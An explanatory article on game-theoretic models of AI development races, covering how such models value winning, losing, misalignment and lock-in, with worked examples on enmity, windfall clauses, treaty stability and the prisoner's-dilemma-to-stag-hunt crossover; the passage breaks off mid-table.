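# How AI race models value their outcomes: winners, alignment and lock-in

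## What a race model has to put a value on

An AI race model is a formal model in which two or more parties choose how fast or how safely to build a powerful AI, and the first to finish largely decides what follows. The parties may be research teams, companies or states. Researchers use such models to ask whether a party should speed up for fear of a rival or slow down for fear of an accident. The answer depends partly on probabilities, such as the chance that a hurriedly built AI escapes its makers' control, and partly on how the modeller values the possible results: a party's own victory, a rival's victory, a catastrophe, or a world in which nobody builds the AI at all.

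### Players, choices and payoffs

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early and very compact race model. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a randomly assigned level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster. Suppose one team has capability 1.5 and chooses safety 0.9, for a score of 0.6, while a rival with capability 1.2 chooses safety 0.4, for a score of 0.8. The less capable rival wins, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

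Later models change the details but keep the players, the choice between speed and safety, a chance of finishing first that depends on everyone's choices, a chance that the finished AI is aligned, and the payoffs. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reduces the players to two states and the choice to two options. A state either pauses, which counts as full safety, or races at a safety level of 0.85, which means a 15% risk of catastrophe. The possible outcomes for each state are a safe win, a safe loss (the rival wins, but the AI stays under control) or a catastrophe that ruins both.

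Here, an AI is aligned if it does what the winner intends, even if those intentions are bad or poorly thought out, and misaligned if it does not. In Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), an imagined defender of racing worries that a rival might succeed at alignment and then fix a half-considered version of its values in place. This would be a case of lock-in, the use of powerful technology such as AI to make sure that particular values control the future permanently. A perfectly aligned AI could carry out a foolish lock-in, so knowing that the winner's AI is aligned is not enough to determine what kind of world follows.

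A race model also has to specify whose payoffs it uses. In a 2023 essay for Time, Grace observes that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people but a great deal to researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune. If a model uses a company's payoffs, its results can be used to advise that company, but a government or the public could rank the same outcomes differently.

### The outcome tree and expected utility

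An outcome tree branches first on who wins, then on whether the winner's AI is aligned, and then on which world results. Each branch has a probability, and each end of the tree has a utility, a number for how good the decision-maker considers that world. Armstrong and colleagues stop after the second branching and value the results directly. Grace's 2022 model adds the third, so each combination of winner and alignment leads to several possible worlds.

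To compare two courses of action, a party needs one number for each whole tree. Orthodox decision theory supplies expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes as a weighted sum: multiply the utility of each possible result by its probability, and add up. For a race the sum runs over winners, then alignment states, then worlds:

**EU = Σ(winners) Σ(alignment states) Σ(worlds) P(winner) × P(alignment state | winner) × P(world | winner, alignment state) × U(world)**

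The vertical bar means "given". If the party cares who rules even when two worlds are otherwise alike, each world's description has to include its ruler. Going faster or slower changes the probabilities in the formula, usually the first two, but not the utilities.

A small decision tree with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Developer A is deciding whether to race against developer B, who will race either way. If A races, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner's AI has a 70% chance of being aligned. If A holds back, its chance of winning falls to 30%, but if it does win, its AI has a 90% chance of being aligned. If B wins, the chance that its AI is aligned is still 70%.

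If A builds an aligned AI, there is a 90% chance of utopia and a 10% chance of a mediocre lock-in, in which the world stays permanently at a small fraction of its potential. If B builds it, the chances are 60% and 40%. A misaligned AI leads to doom, whoever builds it. A assigns a utility of 1 to utopia, 0.2 to the mediocre lock-in and 0 to doom.

| Winner | Winner's AI | World | Utility to A | Probability if A races | Probability if A holds back |
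|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | aligned | utopia | 1 | 0.315 | 0.243 |
| A | aligned | mediocre lock-in | 0.2 | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| A | misaligned | doom | 0 | 0.150 | 0.030 |
| B | aligned | utopia | 1 | 0.210 | 0.294 |
| B | aligned | mediocre lock-in | 0.2 | 0.140 | 0.196 |
| B | misaligned | doom | 0 | 0.150 | 0.210 |

Each outcome's probability is the product of the probabilities along the branches leading to it. The first entry for racing, for instance, is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.315. Racing gives A 0.525 from the two utopia rows and 0.035 from the two lock-in rows, for an expected utility of 0.560. Holding back gives 0.537 from utopia and about 0.045 from lock-in, for a total of 0.582, so A does slightly better by holding back. This makes a mediocre lock-in more likely, because B wins more often, but it also cuts the total chance of doom from 30% to 24%, which outweighs the added lock-in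 risk on A's values.

Published models often reduce the tree of outcomes to a single formula. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the payoff to the first party to deploy is the chance of alignment times the winner's share of the prize, minus the chance of misalignment times the damage, minus the cost of investment. This formula distinguishes only two outcomes, alignment and misalignment, and values them in money instead of utils.

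### Why the zero and the unit are free

A's numbers are partly arbitrary, because multiplying all of a person's utilities by any positive number and adding any constant changes none of their choices (u′ = a·u + b, with a above zero). The encyclopedia illustrates how to measure utility with three holiday destinations. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and regards a guaranteed trip to Bangkok as exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. Both scales describe the same preferences, because Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff in each.

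Temperature scales work the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different-sized degrees, but if one temperature gap is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice as large in Fahrenheit. Likewise, only ratios of differences in utility are meaningful. If A gives the mediocre lock-in a utility of 0.2, with doom at 0 and utopia at 1, A is indifferent between the mediocre lock-in for certain and a gamble with a 20% chance of utopia and an 80% chance of doom. A could equally have assigned −40 to doom, −20 to the mediocre lock-in and 60 to utopia. Racing would then score 16 and holding back about 18.2, so holding back would still be the better choice.

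Authors use this freedom to fix the values of two outcomes. Armstrong and colleagues set a team's own success at 1 and disaster at 0. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) instead sets a cooperative agreement between the rivals at 1 and doom at 0, and expresses the value of winning the race on that scale. A value of 2 for winning then means that winning is twice as far above doom as cooperation is. Winning is "twice as good as cooperation" only in this sense, because the ratio would change if the zero were set elsewhere.

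A model with three outcomes has one free value parameter, because two of the outcomes fix the scale and only the third still has to be placed on it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the third outcome is a rival's success, and a number called enmity sets its value. Each additional outcome, such as a world in which nobody builds the AI, adds another free parameter.

Counting this way can expose a redundant parameter. Roussel and colleagues have three outcomes but two value parameters, the winner's advantage W and the cost of catastrophe C, measured against a safe win worth 1. Take the safe loss as worth 1 − W and the catastrophe as worth −C. Shifting and rescaling these values so that catastrophe is worth 0 and the safe win is worth 1 makes the safe loss worth 1 − W/(1 + C). Choices should therefore depend only on W/(1 + C), which is the drop in value from a safe win to a safe loss divided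 by the drop from a safe win to catastrophe. A state with W = 1 and C = 1 should make the same choices as a state with W = 0.5 and C = 0, although only the first appears to fear catastrophe.

According to the encyclopedia, utilities of this kind cannot be compared between people. If A and B both assign 1 to utopia and 0 to doom, that is no evidence that they want utopia equally badly. Race models mostly do not need this comparison, since each party weighs its own options on its own scale. But anyone who adds the two parties' utilities to find the best result "for the world" also assumes that the two scales are comparable.

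### Nash equilibrium and four games

In the small tree, B raced no matter what. Usually B's choice also depends on what it expects A to do, so the modeller needs a way to find stable combinations of choices. The standard one is the Nash equilibrium, a combination in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who favour different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Both going to the first shop is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the second. The concept identifies stable outcomes, but it does not predict which one will occur or mean that the friends will like it. For an AI race, Armstrong and colleagues imagine the teams reaching an equilibrium gradually, as each reduces its safety a little in response to the others' reductions.

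When two parties each choose between racing and holding back, four payoffs describe the whole game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives their customary names:

- R, the reward, goes to each party if both hold back.
- T, the temptation, goes to a party that races while the other holds back.
- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a party that holds back while the other races.
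- P, the punishment, goes to each party if both race.

The order of the four determines the kind of game.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Best reply to a rival who holds back | Best reply to a rival who races | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | race | race | both race |
| Stag hunt | R above T and P, both above S | hold back | race | both hold back, or both race |
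| Harmony | R > S > T > P, or R > T > S > P | hold back | hold back | both hold back |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | race | race | both race |

The two orders for harmony appear in *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* (2012), and the order for deadlock appears in *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025). Both sides race in a prisoner's dilemma and in a deadlock, because racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. But an enforceable agreement to stop would leave both sides better off in a prisoner's dilemma and worse off in a deadlock.

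The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could leave to hunt a hare alone. In this game, an agreement needs no enforcement once each side trusts the other to keep it, so the difficulty is establishing that trust. A hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to stay or leave should go after the hare whenever T + P is greater than R + S.

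*Opportunistic Migration in Spatial Evolutionary Games* (2013) notes that multiplying all the payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant does not change the Nash equilibria.

A single race can be any of the four games, depending on the probability p that an unsafe player loses everything. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) compares players who always develop safely with players who never do. Two safe players get 59 each, and a safe player facing an unsafe one gets 5.4. An unsafe player who avoids the loss gets 121.6 against a safe rival and 68 against another unsafe one. Below p = 0.515, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe. The game is a deadlock below about 0.13, where two unsafe players do better than two safe ones, and a prisoner's dilemma from there up to 0.515. Between 0.515 and 0.921, there are two equilibria, both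 safe and both unsafe, so the game is a stag hunt. In this range, a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe does better on average by being unsafe until p reaches about 0.66. Above 0.921, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe, and the game is harmony.

That example changed only the risk, but a change in values can have the same effect. At p = 0.3, the temptation is worth about 85 and mutual safety 59, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A party that valued mutual safety at 90 would face a stag hunt at the same risk.

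Disagreements about the AI race often come from differences in which outcomes the models value. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each rival a utility equal to its own capability minus a multiple of the other's. This utility leaves out disaster, and alignment work slows capability down, so each side cuts that work to the minimum. Roussel and colleagues include catastrophe, set no limit on how bad it can be, and find that once it is bad enough, each state does best to pause.

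Other changes in value do not affect the advice. In the small tree, A should hold back whether the mediocre lock-in is worth 0.2, 0.5 or 0. The advice changes only if that world is worth less than −0.25, which is much worse than doom on A's scale. So which values in a race model change the advice between racing and holding back?

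## Models with three outcomes: winning, losing and disaster

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity, written e, is the only value that can change the advice drawn from it. Enmity is how much worse a team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 in a disaster. At e = 0, the team does not care who builds a safe AI. At e = 0.4, it considers a rival's safe victory 40% as bad as a disaster, and at e = 1 it considers the two equally bad.

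### How much safety the teams choose

The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the AI, and only that team's precautions affect the chance of disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Abandoning all precautions adds at most one point to a team's score. That point is larger than any possible gap in capability if μ is 0.5, but only a tenth of the largest possible gap if μ is 10. A higher μ therefore makes capability matter more relative to cutting precautions.

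How much safety a team should choose depends on what it knows about the teams' capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), for teams that know only their own, and for teams that know everyone's. They thought the first case was close to AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

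The no-information case is the easiest to solve. Suppose two teams choose the same safety level s, so each wins half the time. One team considers lowering its safety level by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, because that is how often the rival's capability exceeds its own by less than ε. Winning instead of losing is worth 1 − (1 − e) = e, provided that the AI is aligned, which has probability s. The expected gain is ε·s·e/μ.
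- In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster rises by ε. The expected loss is ε/2.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s·e/μ = 1/2, and

**s = μ/(2e)**, or full safety if this comes to more than 1.

If μ = 1.5 and enmity is 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.75 and the risk of disaster is 25%. If enmity is 0.5, the formula gives 1.5, so both teams choose full safety and the risk is zero. With n teams, n replaces the 2 in the formula.

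When everyone's capability is public, the leader's choice of safety depends on its margin over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to the second team at enmity e. The leader can raise its safety until these two values are equal, at s = Δ/e, again capped at 1. A leader with a margin of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 at enmity 1, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster. At enmity 0.5 it chooses 0.6, for a 40% risk, and at enmity 0.3 or below it takes no risk.

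A team that knows only its own capability x chooses x/(1 + e) in a two-team race, so weaker teams take bigger risks. Averaging over all possible capabilities, with μ = 1.5, gives these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% | 70% | 40% |
| Only their own | 50% | 33% | 75% | 58% |
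| Everyone's | 52% | 30% | 75% | 54% |

Lower enmity never increases the risk in this model. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

More teams usually increase the risk of disaster, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and the winner among many teams is rarely weak. At μ = 4 and enmity 0.5, the risk of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

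The result on information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Teams are safest when they know nothing. In the two-team columns, public knowledge is slightly more dangerous than private knowledge at enmity 1 and slightly safer at enmity 0.5. In the abstract of the 2016 *AI & Society* version, they make their advice conditional on the results persisting "in more realistic models and analysis".

### When luck affects who wins

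In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the three payoffs but make the winner depend partly on chance. A state whose score is k higher than its rival's wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m·k)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 99% at m = 50.

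More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety is more likely to change the winner. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close cut safety drastically. The second effect outweighs the first only if a state with a small lead is very likely to win. In an example with enmity 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6.

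Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the harm that secrecy can do. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. When the United States learned of its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case fits the model but does not test it against other explanations.

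Enmity still reduces safety whatever the states know, so this part of the 2013 model has held up better than the part about information. Enmity does more damage if the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, for instance through a failed test. Suppose the winner's precautions determine a share γ of overall safety and the loser's determine the rest. A state's precautions then protect its own victory with weight γ and its rival's victory with weight 1 − γ. The state values its rival's victory at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. With no information about capabilities, equilibrium safety is γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e) times its level when only the winner's precautions matter (unless both levels are at the ceiling). If both sides' precautions count equally, safety falls to half that level at enmity 1 and three quarters at enmity 0.5.

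Enmity also affects whether a state that is behind will take risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before they know how to limit its dangers. In this model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader does not use the technology unless it catches up.

### What these payoffs rule out

Enmity ranges from 0, where a team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, to 1, where it considers that victory as bad as disaster. Teams that hate each other enough to prefer disaster would have enmity above 1. Armstrong and colleagues mention such teams but leave them out of their analysis. The limit of 1 also excludes a rival whose perfectly controlled AI would bring about a lock-in worse than disaster.

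There is no such restriction in the other direction. The ratio W/(1 + C) in Roussel and colleagues' model is the same quantity as enmity, e, so a very low e represents a catastrophe far worse than any defeat.

All of a team's safe victories are also worth 1, whether the team goes on to build a utopia or locks in something mediocre. This simplification is harmless if the 1 is an average over the worlds that might follow and that average does not change with the speed of the race. Averaging in this way reduces the small decision tree in the previous section to three outcomes. With doom at 0, an aligned victory by A was worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 to A, and an aligned victory by B was worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. A's enmity is therefore 1 − 0.68/0.92, or about 0.26. A can have this much enmity without disliking B, as long as it expects B to do worse with the AI.

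However, the average doesn't distinguish a hurried victory from a careful one. If a team that wins in a hurry is more likely to lock in foolish values, even with an aligned AI, its victory should be worth less the faster it goes. In this model, the only downside of speed is a greater chance of disaster.

### How a windfall clause reduces enmity

If enmity makes a race dangerous, competitors can make it safer by agreeing to share the winnings. Under a windfall clause, AI developers promise to give a large part of any extreme profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model. The winner donates a share τ of the prize. Donation enmity, written d here, is how much worse it is for a firm if the prize goes to those causes than if the firm keeps it, again on a scale where 1 is as bad as disaster.

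A safe victory is now worth 1 − τd. A rival's safe victory is worth (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d), because the losing firm also gets some satisfaction from the donations. The winner and the loser value the donations equally, so they drop out of the difference between winning and losing, which shrinks from e to (1 − τ)e. Dividing by the new distance from a safe victory to disaster gives the effective enmity:

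**e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)**

If two firms with enmity 0.5 know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 without a clause. If both firms pledge half the prize to causes with a donation enmity of 0.4, effective enmity falls to 0.25/0.8, or about 0.31, and the leader raises its safety to 0.96. Victory is then worth 0.8 to the leader instead of 1, but its expected utility rises from 0.60 to 0.77 because it is much less likely to cause a disaster. The other firm's expected utility rises from 0.30 to 0.53.

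The leader would do best to pledge about 53%, the smallest pledge that makes full safety its best choice. More generally, Bova and colleagues find that whenever there is some risk and donation enmity is 0.5 or less, some clause benefits both the leader and its rivals. More dangerous races leave more room for an agreement, since a firm whose race will probably end in disaster loses little by pledging its winnings.

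The same holds for firms that sign before they know who is ahead. With μ = 2 and enmity 0.5, two such firms gain even from pledging the whole prize if donation enmity is at most about 0.4.

These gains depend on firms joining the clause and keeping to it. Bova and colleagues address the first condition by having the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. The second is harder to guarantee, because a firm that wins the race might become powerful enough to obstruct any court that tried to make it pay. Bova and colleagues also assume that the winner can divide the prize and transfer part of it, which is reasonable for profits. But if a state fears its rival's victory because of how the rival would govern, donations may do little to reduce that enmity.

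### A rule for trading safety against speed

An equilibrium describes where everyone's choices end up. A single developer may have a narrower question: given what its rival is doing, should it move a little more effort from safety to speed? The 2018 post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* contains a rule for this. The developer should make the move only if

**(relative loss in alignment chance) / (relative gain in winning chance) < relative loss of value when the rival wins.**

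"Relative" means as a share of the current level, so a fall in the chance of alignment from 80% to 76% is a relative loss of 5%.

To derive the rule, let f be the developer's chance of winning, s₁ the chance that its AI is aligned if it wins, and s₂ the same chance for its rival. Let an aligned AI be worth a to the developer if it wins and b if the rival wins, with a misaligned AI worth 0. The developer's expected utility is

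**f·a·s₁ + (1 − f)·b·s₂.**

A small move towards speed raises f by Δf and lowers s₁ by Δs. The higher chance of winning adds Δf·(a·s₁ − b·s₂), and the lower chance of alignment subtracts f·a·Δs. The move pays if the gain is larger than the loss. Dividing both by a·s₁·Δf gives

**(Δs/s₁)/(Δf/f) < 1 − (b·s₂)/(a·s₁).**

With a = 1 and b = 1 − e, and both sides equally likely to build an aligned AI, the right-hand side equals the enmity e. Suppose a developer can raise its chance of winning from 40% to 44%, a relative gain of 10%, by letting its chance of alignment fall from 80% to 76%, a relative loss of 5%. The ratio of loss to gain is 0.5. If the rival's alignment chance is also 80%, the developer should speed up at enmity 0.6, where doing so raises its expected utility from 0.512 to 0.514, but not at enmity 0.4, where speeding up lowers its expected utility from 0.608 to 0.603.

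The no-information race between two teams follows the same rule. Lowering safety by ε cuts the chance of alignment by a fraction ε/s and raises the chance of winning by a fraction 2ε/μ, so the ratio of loss to gain is μ/(2s). Setting this ratio equal to e gives s = μ/(2e) again.

The rival's safety matters as well as its values. With enmity still at 0.4, a rival with only a 40% chance of alignment raises the right-hand side to 0.7, and the developer should speed up after all. A rival with a 95% chance of alignment lowers it to 0.29. If the rival is so much safer that (1 − e)s₂ exceeds s₁, the right-hand side is negative and the developer should move effort towards safety instead.

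A rival's recklessness can justify speeding up even without enmity. Suppose a developer would be equally happy with an aligned AI from either side, but its rival is rushing. As the developer moves towards the rival's allocation of effort, its chance of winning rises steadily from p to 1/2, and the chance that its AI would be aligned falls steadily to the rival's level. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* originally gave the wrong condition for this case. According to a reader's correction, which the author accepted, the developer should start to speed up only if p is below 1/4. This threshold doesn't depend on how reckless the rival is, because a more reckless rival is worse to lose to but also worse to imitate, and the two effects cancel.

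The rule applies only if the chance of winning changes gradually. If the faster side always wins and each side knows the other's choice, a tiny increase in speed can turn certain defeat into certain victory, and that gain outweighs any tiny loss of safety. Another reader objected that the worst incentives come from rewards along the way, since each slightly stronger system brings in money and staff for the next. A model of a single race with a single prize omits these rewards.

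### A treaty with defeat valued at zero

In the models described so far, somebody always builds the AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* contains a model of two states that have agreed to restrict AI development, with special hardware on AI chips to check that they comply. If one state secretly breaks the agreement and the other finds out, an unrestricted race follows. As before, cooperation is worth 1 and doom is worth 0. Winning the race safely is worth U(W). Losing it to the other state is worth 0, the same as doom, which corresponds to an enmity of exactly 1 in the terms used above.

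A state that breaks the agreement first gains if

**U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) > 1,**

where P(W | D) is its chance of winning the race if it defects first. With U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1, a state defects only if it has more than a 74% chance of winning. If inspectors discover violations quickly, the defector gets little head start and its chance stays close to 50%, so the treaty should hold.

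Whether a state defects depends heavily on U(W), the value of winning. The report sets it at 1.5 as a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might put U(W) between 2 and 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep what it had would put it near 1. At a 50% chance of winning and a 10% chance of doom, a state defects if U(W) is above about 2.2.

The printed condition under which no state would defect, P(doom) > 1/U(W), does not follow from the inequality. Even a state certain of winning stays in the treaty if U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) is below 1, so the correct condition is P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W). The two conditions agree at U(W) = 2 but can differ widely elsewhere. For example, if winning is worth 4 and the chance of doom is 30%, no state should defect according to the printed condition, but defecting with an even chance of winning is worth 4 × 0.7 × 0.5 =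 1.4, more than the 1 from cooperating.

The paper acknowledges that valuing defeat at 0 is probably unrealistic, since a state would likely rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If defeat is worth L instead, the defector's expected utility becomes (1 − P(doom)) × [P(W | D) × U(W) + (1 − P(W | D)) × L]. The table shows the minimum probability of winning at which a state defects.

| U(W) | P(doom) | Defeat worth 0 | Defeat worth 0.5 |
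|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 74% | 61% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 56% | 41% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 75% | 66% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 11% | 6% |

A milder defeat makes the treaty less stable, whereas lower enmity makes the race in Armstrong and colleagues' model safer. In their model, a team that slows down is more likely to lose, so it slows down more readily if losing is less bad. In the treaty model, a state holds back by keeping the agreement, and it faces defeat only if it breaks out and loses the race. A milder defeat therefore makes breaking out more attractive.

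In the treaty model, a defector also cannot trade speed for safety once the race has begun, although in practice a state with a commanding lead could slow down to reduce the risk of doom. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore suggests that the model somewhat overstates the stability of very weak agreements.

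## How the cost of disaster changes the game

The teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model can choose how carefully to race, but not whether anyone builds the AI. If both sides can also choose not to build it, a high enough cost of disaster turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where a mutual pause needs trust but no enforcement. Grace showed this in 2022 with three small games in which two players each choose whether to build or pass, and nothing changes if both pass.

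### Grace's three games

In the arms race, building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other owns, worth ten units. In the suicide race, everything is destroyed if anyone builds, so both players lose their ten units and each builder also loses the unit it spent. The safety-or-suicide race combines the two. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed and a 50% chance that the players redistribute their possessions as in the arms race.

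All three games are the same except for the probability of doom, p. For instance, a lone builder gets 9 if the world survives and −11 if it does not, for an average payoff of 9 − 20p.

| Choices | Arms race (p = 0) | Safety-or-suicide race (p = 0.5) | Suicide race (p = 1) | Any p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build while the rival passes | 9 | −1 | −11 | 9 − 20p |
| Pass while the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
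| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 | −1 − 10p |

If the rival passes, building is better than passing when 9 − 20p is above 0, which means p is below 0.45. If the rival builds, building is better when −1 − 10p is above −10, which means p is below 0.9. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when p is below 0.45, a stag hunt from 0.45 to 0.9 and harmony above 0.9.

At p = 0.5, a player should pass only if it is at least 80% confident that the other player will pass too. The required confidence is (9 − 10p)/(10p), which falls to 50% at p = 0.6 and to zero at p = 0.9. Above that point, Grace argues, the world would avoid AI the way it avoids eating sand. Nobody needs a treaty against eating sand, because almost everyone knows it is a bad idea.

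Grace made these numbers up and points out that the loss from human extinction is more than ten times the cost of the research needed to build powerful AI. With these numbers, a player loses ten units from either defeat or doom, so both players have an enmity of 1, in the terms of the previous section. Even so, they would rather both pass than build at a 50% risk of doom.

Suppose that doom has a payoff of −100 and defeat still has a payoff of −10. A lone builder's expected payoff is now 9 − 110p, so the prisoner's dilemma ends at a risk of about 8% instead of 45%. The upper threshold stays at 90% because, once the rival builds, a player faces the same chance of doom whether it builds or passes, so the payoff for doom doesn't affect its choice.

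*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses the same cancellation to argue that racing is the only rational strategy, even when there is existential risk. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the result as a "suicide region", in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. The argument works if the chance of disaster is the same whatever a player does. That is true when the rival will build regardless, but if the rival would not build, the player can avoid the risk by not building either, so the loss from disaster no longer cancels.

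### The crossover between the two games

In August 2026, Vaughn Papenhausen, who teaches philosophy, published *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* on the forum LessWrong. The post gives a general formula for the point at which the game changes. If nobody builds, each side gets 0. A side that wins with an aligned AI gains W, the loser loses the same amount, and doom costs each side |D|. A lone builder always wins, and if both build, each has an even chance. Building itself costs nothing. The payoffs are then:

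- Both pause: 0.
- Build while the rival pauses: (1 − p)W − p|D|.
- Pause while the rival builds: −(1 − p)W − p|D|.
- Both build: −p|D|, because the possible gain and loss from the race average out to zero.

Building against a paused rival stops paying when (1 − p)W equals p|D|, or

**p\* = W/(W + |D|).**

Below this crossover the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it the game is a stag hunt. The crossover is at 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is 9 times as bad, and 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. In Grace's games, W and |D| both equal 10, so the formula gives 50%, but her threshold is 45% because her builder also loses one unit.

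Papenhausen calls a ratio of 9 conservative, since doom means losing control of the future completely and probably extinction. The post notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10% or more. But a 10% risk reaches the crossover only if the ratio is at least 9. For someone who considers doom three times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is at 25%. The badness of doom and the value of winning are both measured against the world in which nobody builds, so the ratio also depends on how good that world is.

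The formula for the crossover includes neither the payoff for losing nor the odds in a mutual race. It compares building alone with a mutual pause, and neither is a race that a party could lose. A state's fear of defeat, however strong, therefore cannot by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

The payoff for losing affects how a mutual race compares with a mutual pause. Suppose losing is half as bad as winning is good. If the AI is aligned, a mutual race with even odds is then worth a quarter of W to each side. If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, both sides prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause when p is below about 2.7%. The game is a deadlock below that point, a prisoner's dilemma from there to 10%, and a stag hunt above 10%. If one side is more likely to win, the game can also be a deadlock for that side alone when p is low.

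Harmony appears only at p = 1 in this model, because building is free and a second builder adds no danger. In reply to a reader, Papenhausen observed that harmony becomes much more common if the loser's AI can also cause doom. Joining the race then increases the danger, so a state may do better by staying out even if its rival is building. Suppose each AI independently has a probability p of causing doom, and doom is again 9 times as bad as winning is good. The prisoner's dilemma still ends at p = 10%, but harmony begins at about 11%, so the game is a stag hunt only in the narrow range between them.

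A race could also start a war. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing also imply a higher risk of conflict between great powers. Those reasons are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They too conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, where each side would hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. Adding a risk of war to the lone builder's payoff would lower the crossover further.

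### Four worlds when a pause only delays the AI

Roussel and colleagues define W as the drop in value from a safe win to a safe loss, whereas Papenhausen's W is how much better it is to win than to have no AI at all. As before, C is the cost of losing control of the AI, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

A pause also means something different, because if both states pause, one of them still builds the AI in the end, with full precautions. A mutual pause gives each state the same chance of winning as a mutual race, without the danger, so both always prefer it to racing each other and a deadlock cannot occur. They may still fail to pause together, because racing against a paused rival improves a state's chance of winning.

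How much it improves that chance depends on luck, written σ. If two equally capable states face each other and only one races, that state wins 82% of the time at σ = 0.1 and 68% of the time at σ = 0.2. Let P be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, s the safety level of a racing state (0.85), and B = (1 − s)/σ. A state should pause against a paused rival if

**C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − e^(−B))/(1 − s) − 1**

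and against a racing rival if

**C ≥ sW(1 − P)(e^B − 1)/(1 − s) − 1.**

Roussel and colleagues divide the possible combinations of these thresholds into four strategic worlds:

- In *preemption*, the only stable outcome is for both states to race.
- In *trust*, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, as in a stag hunt.
- In *safe harmony*, the only stable outcome is for both to pause.
- In *subversion*, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

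For two equally capable states, the formulas put the borders here:

| Winner's advantage W | Luck σ | Preemption | Trust | Safe harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
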